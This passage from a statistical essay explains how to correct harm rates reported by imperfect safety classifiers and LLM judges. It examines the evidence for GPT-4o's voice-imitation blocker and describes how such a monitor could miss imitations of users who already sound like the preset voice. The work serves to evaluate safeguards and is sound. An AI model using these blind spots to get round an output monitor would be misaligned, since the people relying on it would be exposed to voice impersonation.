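However, PPI needs the labelled outputs to be representative of the unlabelled ones, including in the proportion that are harmful. Suppose the evaluator in the example had instead labelled 250 harmful and 250 harmless outputs, to measure both error rates well. The judge would flag about 211 of the 500, which is 39 (7.8 percentage points) fewer than are really harmful. PPI would add 7.8 points to the judge's 12% and report 19.8%, about twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 10%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of harmful outputs.

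When Lee and colleagues call their method robust to distribution shift, they mean that it can handle a change in how common harm is. The method still assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption, as rewriting answers as stories did for the HarmBench classifier. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for each style, using them to correct each style's measured rate of harm, and averaging the corrected rates in proportion to how common each style is.

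PPI also has a problem with rare harms. If the judge and the people agree on all 500 labelled outputs, the usual formula treats the judge as perfect. But by the rule of 3, the judge could still be wrong on up to 0.6% of outputs, which is more than the corrected rate in the first example.

### Multiplying by the judge's precision

A simpler correction multiplies the flagged share by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it to correct jailbreak success rates. It removes the false alarms but ignores the harmful answers that the judge missed, so even a perfectly measured precision gives

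$$f \times \text{precision} = \pi\,\mathrm{Se},$$

which is too low unless the judge finds everything. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge on 200 responses, of which people called 112 unsafe. The judge missed 13 of these and raised one false alarm, so it flagged 100 responses with a precision of 99%. Multiplying 50% by 0.99 gives 49.5%, although the true rate in this sample is 56%. Dividing by the sensitivity, 99/112, gives the right answer.

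For rare harms, having people check every flagged output is better than estimating specificity. In the example with 20 flags, if they confirm 10 and the sensitivity is 0.90, the estimate is 10/0.90, or about 11 harmful outputs in 2,000. The evaluator no longer needs to know whether the specificity is 0.995 or 0.990, but still needs a sensitivity estimate that includes harmful outputs the judge didn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* couldn't estimate sensitivity from flagged answers alone.

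Because precision depends on how common harm is, precision measured on one jailbreak method doesn't apply to another. Multiplying by precision can also give the wrong result when the success rate counts requests instead of answers. With a precision of 22%, a request with one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being a real success. If the judge flags five answers to the same request and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. Multiplying by 0.22 would then greatly understate the jailbreak's success rate.

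If false alarms are negligible, an evaluator can also leave the rate uncorrected and call it a minimum. For example, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports its overall rate of state-aligned answers as "at least 10.91%".

### Group shares in audits of image generators

The same formula applies when a classifier counts the men and women in generated pictures. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, replace sensitivity and specificity with the classifier's accuracy on women, $a_w$, and on men, $a_m$. If it labels a share $f$ of the pictures as women, the corrected share is

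$$\pi_w = \frac{f-(1-a_m)}{a_w-(1-a_m)}.$$

In a test of this correction, people labeled about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In the StyleGAN2 images, 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier that was 94.7% accurate on women and 98.3% accurate on men estimated the share at 61.0%. The correction gives (0.610 − 0.017)/(0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%, which reduces the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. A weaker classifier's estimate was 53.2%, which made the generator look almost balanced, and the correction raised it to 63.6%.

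The correction is still needed when the scorer's average accuracy is close to 99%. For the Stable Diffusion prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the images showed women, but CLIP labelled 20.3% as women. CLIP mislabelled only about 2.5% of the men, but men made up four-fifths of the images, so those mistakes added about 2 points to the measured share of women. The correction brought the estimate down to 18.7%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, which are smaller than the smallest uncorrected error on the StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin images.

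Teo and colleagues measured the classifiers' accuracy on real photographs and treated it as exact. Accuracy was similar on images from these generators. But the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the accuracies, and some were too narrow. One 95% interval for StyleGAN2 ran from 62.8% to 63.8%, which excludes the true value of 64.2%.

With more than two groups, the evaluator needs a table showing how often the classifier gives each label to people from each group. Lee and colleagues show how to solve the resulting equations together. In their simulation with six categories and 200 labels, the correction lowered an average count from 312 to 265, where the true count was 250, but raised its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. They suggest merging rare categories when there are too few labels, but merging has the drawback already seen with the "Others" category in audits of race.

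### When the correction fails

The most common mistake is probably using error rates measured on other data. In the earlier gun-removal example, 30% of images still showed a gun, but the detector reported 12%. Correcting that figure with the detector's 90% sensitivity on ordinary images would give 13%, still less than half the true rate.

Comparisons between systems are more fragile, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. If the evaluator uses the same error rates for generators A and B, the difference between the corrected rates is

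$$\pi_A-\pi_B = \frac{f_A-f_B}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

For any judge that is better than guessing, the correction makes the raw difference between the generators larger but can never reverse it. If the judge's errors have put the wrong generator ahead, the correction therefore increases that generator's lead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

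| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but shared rates can still mislead without one. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

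Measuring the scorer's error rates separately for each condition may leave too little data for any conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between them, so it drew no headline conclusion. Its method also allows for the scorer's sensitivity being below 100% even when no misses were observed.

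Too few labels can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative. A negative rate means that the scorer flagged fewer outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate alone would produce. An evaluator should report the upper end of the interval rather than change the negative rate to zero and call the generator harmless, because there are too few labels to support that conclusion.

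Even poor judges can be useful with enough labels. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study in which 14 language models checked feedback on students' faulty programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and the largest error from a majority vote was 14.8 points. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but the labelling took about 200 hours. A much simpler rule rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges objected, and its largest error was 2.8 points.

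## Assessing a published result on voice imitation

While testing spoken conversation with its model GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. In one recording in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from users in noisy places. A fraudster could also try to make the model copy somebody's voice.

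OpenAI therefore allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It trained the model to use them and added a separate classifier that checks the speech during generation and blocks it if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. OpenAI reports the classifier's performance "over a conversation":

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Non-English | 0.95 | 1.0 |

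Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. OpenAI writes that the system catches "100% of meaningful deviations" from the preset voice and concludes that the remaining risk of unauthorised voices is minimal.

### What the classifier compares

OpenAI reveals little about the classifier's design. A footnote mentions a "speaker match classifier", so it probably compares voice embeddings as a speaker verifier does, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this or give a threshold. OpenAI also describes the rule in two ways, first saying that the classifier detects voices outside the approved list, then that it blocks any speaker who doesn't match the chosen preset. Only the second rule would stop the model from slipping from one preset voice into another. The test counted speech in other preset voices as deviations, so OpenAI probably tested the second rule.

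Comparing each reply with a preset voice is a sensible design because the classifier needs to recognise only that voice, not the user's or anybody else's. False matches therefore don't accumulate as they do in a search through thousands of people.

A false match, in which the classifier accepts another voice as the preset, would make OpenAI's claim look stronger than it is. Noise and short clips usually lower the similarity between recordings, so here they would mainly cause false alarms. An imitation of a user who already sounds like the preset voice is harder to detect because it could score above the threshold. A test with few such users could easily miss this weakness.

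### What perfect recall supports

OpenAI doesn't report how many deviations the test contained. The rule of 3 gives the miss rates that a perfect result would leave possible for three assumed sizes:

| Deviations in the test (assumed) | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 100% may also be rounded. A classifier that missed one of 300 deviations would have caught 99.7%, which rounds to 100%, and the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.6%.

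The number of deviations of each kind matters as much as the total. OpenAI's test included speech in other preset voices, a mixture of human recordings, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. Only the last kind shows the model imitating someone, and OpenAI describes accidental imitation as rare, so the test may have contained few examples. If 30 of 300 deviations were imitations, a perfect result would still be consistent with the classifier missing 10% of imitations in general.

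The non-English result has a similar problem, because it combines roughly the 20 most-spoken languages. If 300 deviations were spread evenly over 20 languages, each would have 15, and the classifier could miss up to 18% of the deviations in any one language. OpenAI warns that the classifier's performance will differ between languages, and its red-teaming data had already shown such differences.

Even a modest test could support the claim about accidental imitation. If the model imitates the user in one conversation in 1,000 and the classifier misses 1% of those cases, an imitation goes undetected in one conversation in 100,000. Deliberate misuse is different because the user can keep trying. At the same miss rate, 100 imitations would give a 63% chance that at least one goes undetected, if the misses are independent.

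Results "over a conversation" also don't show how quickly the classifier reacts. It needs some speech before it can judge a voice, and the user may hear that speech. The classifier could catch every deviation by the end of a conversation and still let the user hear several seconds of each one.

### What a precision of 0.96 implies

Precision depends on how common deviations are in the test. If a share $\pi$ of the conversations contain a deviation, the classifier catches all of them, and it wrongly flags a share $F$ of the others, then

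$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)F}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

OpenAI doesn't report $\pi$. If half the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 means a false alarm rate of 0.04/0.96, or about 4.2%. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation in actual use, the classifier would flag that one and about 42 normal ones, so its precision would be about 2.3%.

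Both shares are assumptions, and the answer changes greatly with the first:

| Share of deviations in the test (assumed) | False alarm rate | Precision at one deviation in 1,000 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46% | 18% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| 96% | 100% | 0.1% |

A classifier that blocked every conversation would produce the last row, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96, the same figures OpenAI reports for English. OpenAI obviously didn't release such a classifier. Even a false alarm rate of 4.2% seems high for a product, because it would interrupt about one normal conversation in 24. Either the test contained a smaller share of deviations, or its normal conversations were harder to classify than those of ordinary users. OpenAI could have avoided this guesswork by publishing the false alarm rate, which doesn't depend on how common deviations are.

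The small gap between 0.96 and 0.95 is also hard to interpret. If deviations made up half the English test and 80% of the non-English one, the false alarm rates would be 4.2% and 21%. If they instead made up 44% of the non-English test, both rates would be about 4.2%. In the PDF version of the card, OpenAI adds a note to the non-English result that the system may disconnect more conversations than necessary, and calls this a usability issue. That description is fair because false alarms don't weaken the safety claim. But if false alarms are much more common in some languages, speakers of those languages get a worse product.

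### What a reader would still need

The number of speakers matters more than the number of clips. OpenAI had more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. Even if the classifier had caught an imitation of each of 100 people, it could still consistently miss imitations of up to 3% of people. If the clips came from only ten testers, that figure would be 26%.

A reader also needs the error rates at the threshold OpenAI used, for each language and for groups such as women and older people. A company might reasonably keep the threshold secret to make attacks harder, but it could still publish the error rates at that threshold and at a stricter and a looser one to show how much room for error there is.

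The result also depends on who labelled the clips and what "meaningful" meant to them. A clip's origin settles its label if it is a human recording or speech in another preset voice. For a suspected imitation, somebody probably had to listen and decide whether the model had left the preset voice. That judgement can be unreliable. When Tang and Groh paired different speakers of the same sex, age bracket and accent group, listeners called them the same person in 26% of responses, and the majority was wrong on 11% of the 800 pairs. A labeller who makes this mistake would mark an imitation as normal speech. If the classifier makes the same mistake, the miss is not counted and recall stays at 1.0.

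Labellers could instead compare the clip with the user's real voice, but they might then miss an imitation. Tang and Groh's listeners often heard a clone and its source as different people. They also judged two real recordings of one speaker to be from different people in 31% of responses when the recordings came from separate occasions. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that listeners who know the speaker make this error less often, so the user's friends would be better labellers than strangers.

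Finally, OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the classifier trained on speech from GPT-4o. That training would help, because GPT-4o is the generator the classifier has to check. But if the same people's voices appeared in both the training and test data, the test would overstate how well the classifier handles new users. OpenAI would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the generator.

### What later system cards disclose

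Later cards and safety pages from OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs disclose less about imitated voices, and none of those below gives an error rate for detecting them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers its newer voice models. Testers tried to elicit impersonation with the product's other safeguards switched off, and OpenAI describes the models' behaviour on voice cloning as "policy-compliant by default". This is useful evidence that the 2024 card lacks, because it concerns what the generator does before any classifier intervenes. But OpenAI gives neither the number of attempts nor a failure rate, so readers can't put an upper bound on how often the models fail. The card's scores cover topics such as self-harm and illicit behaviour, so they don't show whether an otherwise safe reply came in the wrong voice.

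OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), written for developers who build on its voice models, mentions classifiers that can stop a conversation over harmful content but doesn't mention voice matching.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports figures related to likeness for a generator of video with sound. For sexual content that uses a person's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe outputs and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. The second figure is a specificity, so it is easier to apply to a different mix of safe and unsafe videos than the precision figure for GPT-4o. The test used thousands of adversarial prompts across all categories, but OpenAI doesn't give the number in each.

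The 98.4% measures how well the safeguards block sexual content, not how well they recognise a real person. OpenAI also blocked videos of public figures and of other people who hadn't consented, but published no error rate for those blocks. For sound, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes automatic scans of speech transcripts and blocks on music that imitates living artists. Transcripts don't record how a voice sounds, so scanning them can't reveal an imitation. The Sora product has been unavailable since April 2026.

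Google's model cards contain no imitation test either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports three capability benchmarks and lists six kinds of prohibited content, none of which is voice imitation. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the voice of a live translation may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession, but doesn't report how often this happens. *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says Google is restricting the video model's ability to change people's speech while it studies how to offer this safely. If the restriction works, it reduces the risk without a scorer, though users could still look for ways around it.

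*Strengthening and protecting elections*, from the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, describes two checks on people who upload a recording to clone. "No Go Voices" is meant to block clones of politicians, celebrities and other well-known people. "Voice CAPTCHA" compares the uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. ElevenLabs could report a false non-match rate for the first check, because the dangerous error is failing to recognise a politician. For the second, it could report a false match rate, which should cover attackers who use live voice conversion as well as strangers, because cloned voices often fooled the verifier that Hong and colleagues tested.

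Researchers already measure voice imitation as a desirable ability. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026) presents a spoken dialogue generator and compares systems by how closely their output resembles a reference speaker, treating higher similarity as better. In English, it reports a similarity of 0.733 for its own system, 0.679 for a Google model and 0.673 for ElevenLabs' Eleven V3. Developers could turn this measurement into a safety result by applying it to conversations in which nobody had asked for a voice clone, with a threshold and a baseline from unrelated speakers.

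### A reporting template

This template follows the steps of an evaluation in order. The example is an invented voice classifier that blocks a spoken assistant when it imitates the user.

| Step | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The failure, the users and product covered, and the rate that would refute the claim | The classifier misses fewer than 2% of replies that imitate an English- or Spanish-speaking user |
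| Validity | What the scorer compares, and its results on matched pairs | Compares each reply with the chosen preset voice; separated similar voices in quiet and noisy clips |
| Threshold | The calibration data, the error rates and the number of comparisons per output | Fixed before the test using 200 other speakers; one comparison per reply |
| Generated outputs | The generator's version, the labellers, sensitivity, specificity and the number of unscorable outputs | May version; two labellers per clip; caught 399 of 400 imitations; blocked 10 of 2,000 normal replies; none unscorable |
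| Independence | Any use of the scorer in building the generator, and any shared data or speakers | No use in training the assistant; no test speakers in the classifier's training data |
| Groups | Errors and sample size for each group | Missed 0 of 200 in English and 1 of 200 in Spanish |
| Judge model, if any | Its version and instructions, its errors against human labels, and changes between runs | None |
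| Sample size | The numbers of people, prompts and outputs, and an interval that allows for repeats | 400 speakers with one imitation each; miss rate at most 1.2% with 95% confidence |
| Correction | Raw and corrected rates, and precision at a stated prevalence | No correction, because people labelled every clip; precision of 17% if one reply in 1,000 is an imitation (assumed) |
| Conclusion | What the results support, and for whom | Supports the claim overall and for English, but not for Spanish alone |

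With one miss in Spanish, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is 2.4%, so the evaluator would need to test more Spanish speakers before making a separate claim about them.

Collecting 400 imitations is the hardest part if the assistant rarely produces them. To test Sora 2's safeguards, OpenAI generated unsafe outputs by running adversarial prompts through a version of the generator trained only to be helpful. A voice developer could similarly collect imitations from a version of the assistant without the training that keeps it to preset voices. The evaluator should report accidental imitations separately, because they may be shorter or noisier than deliberate ones.
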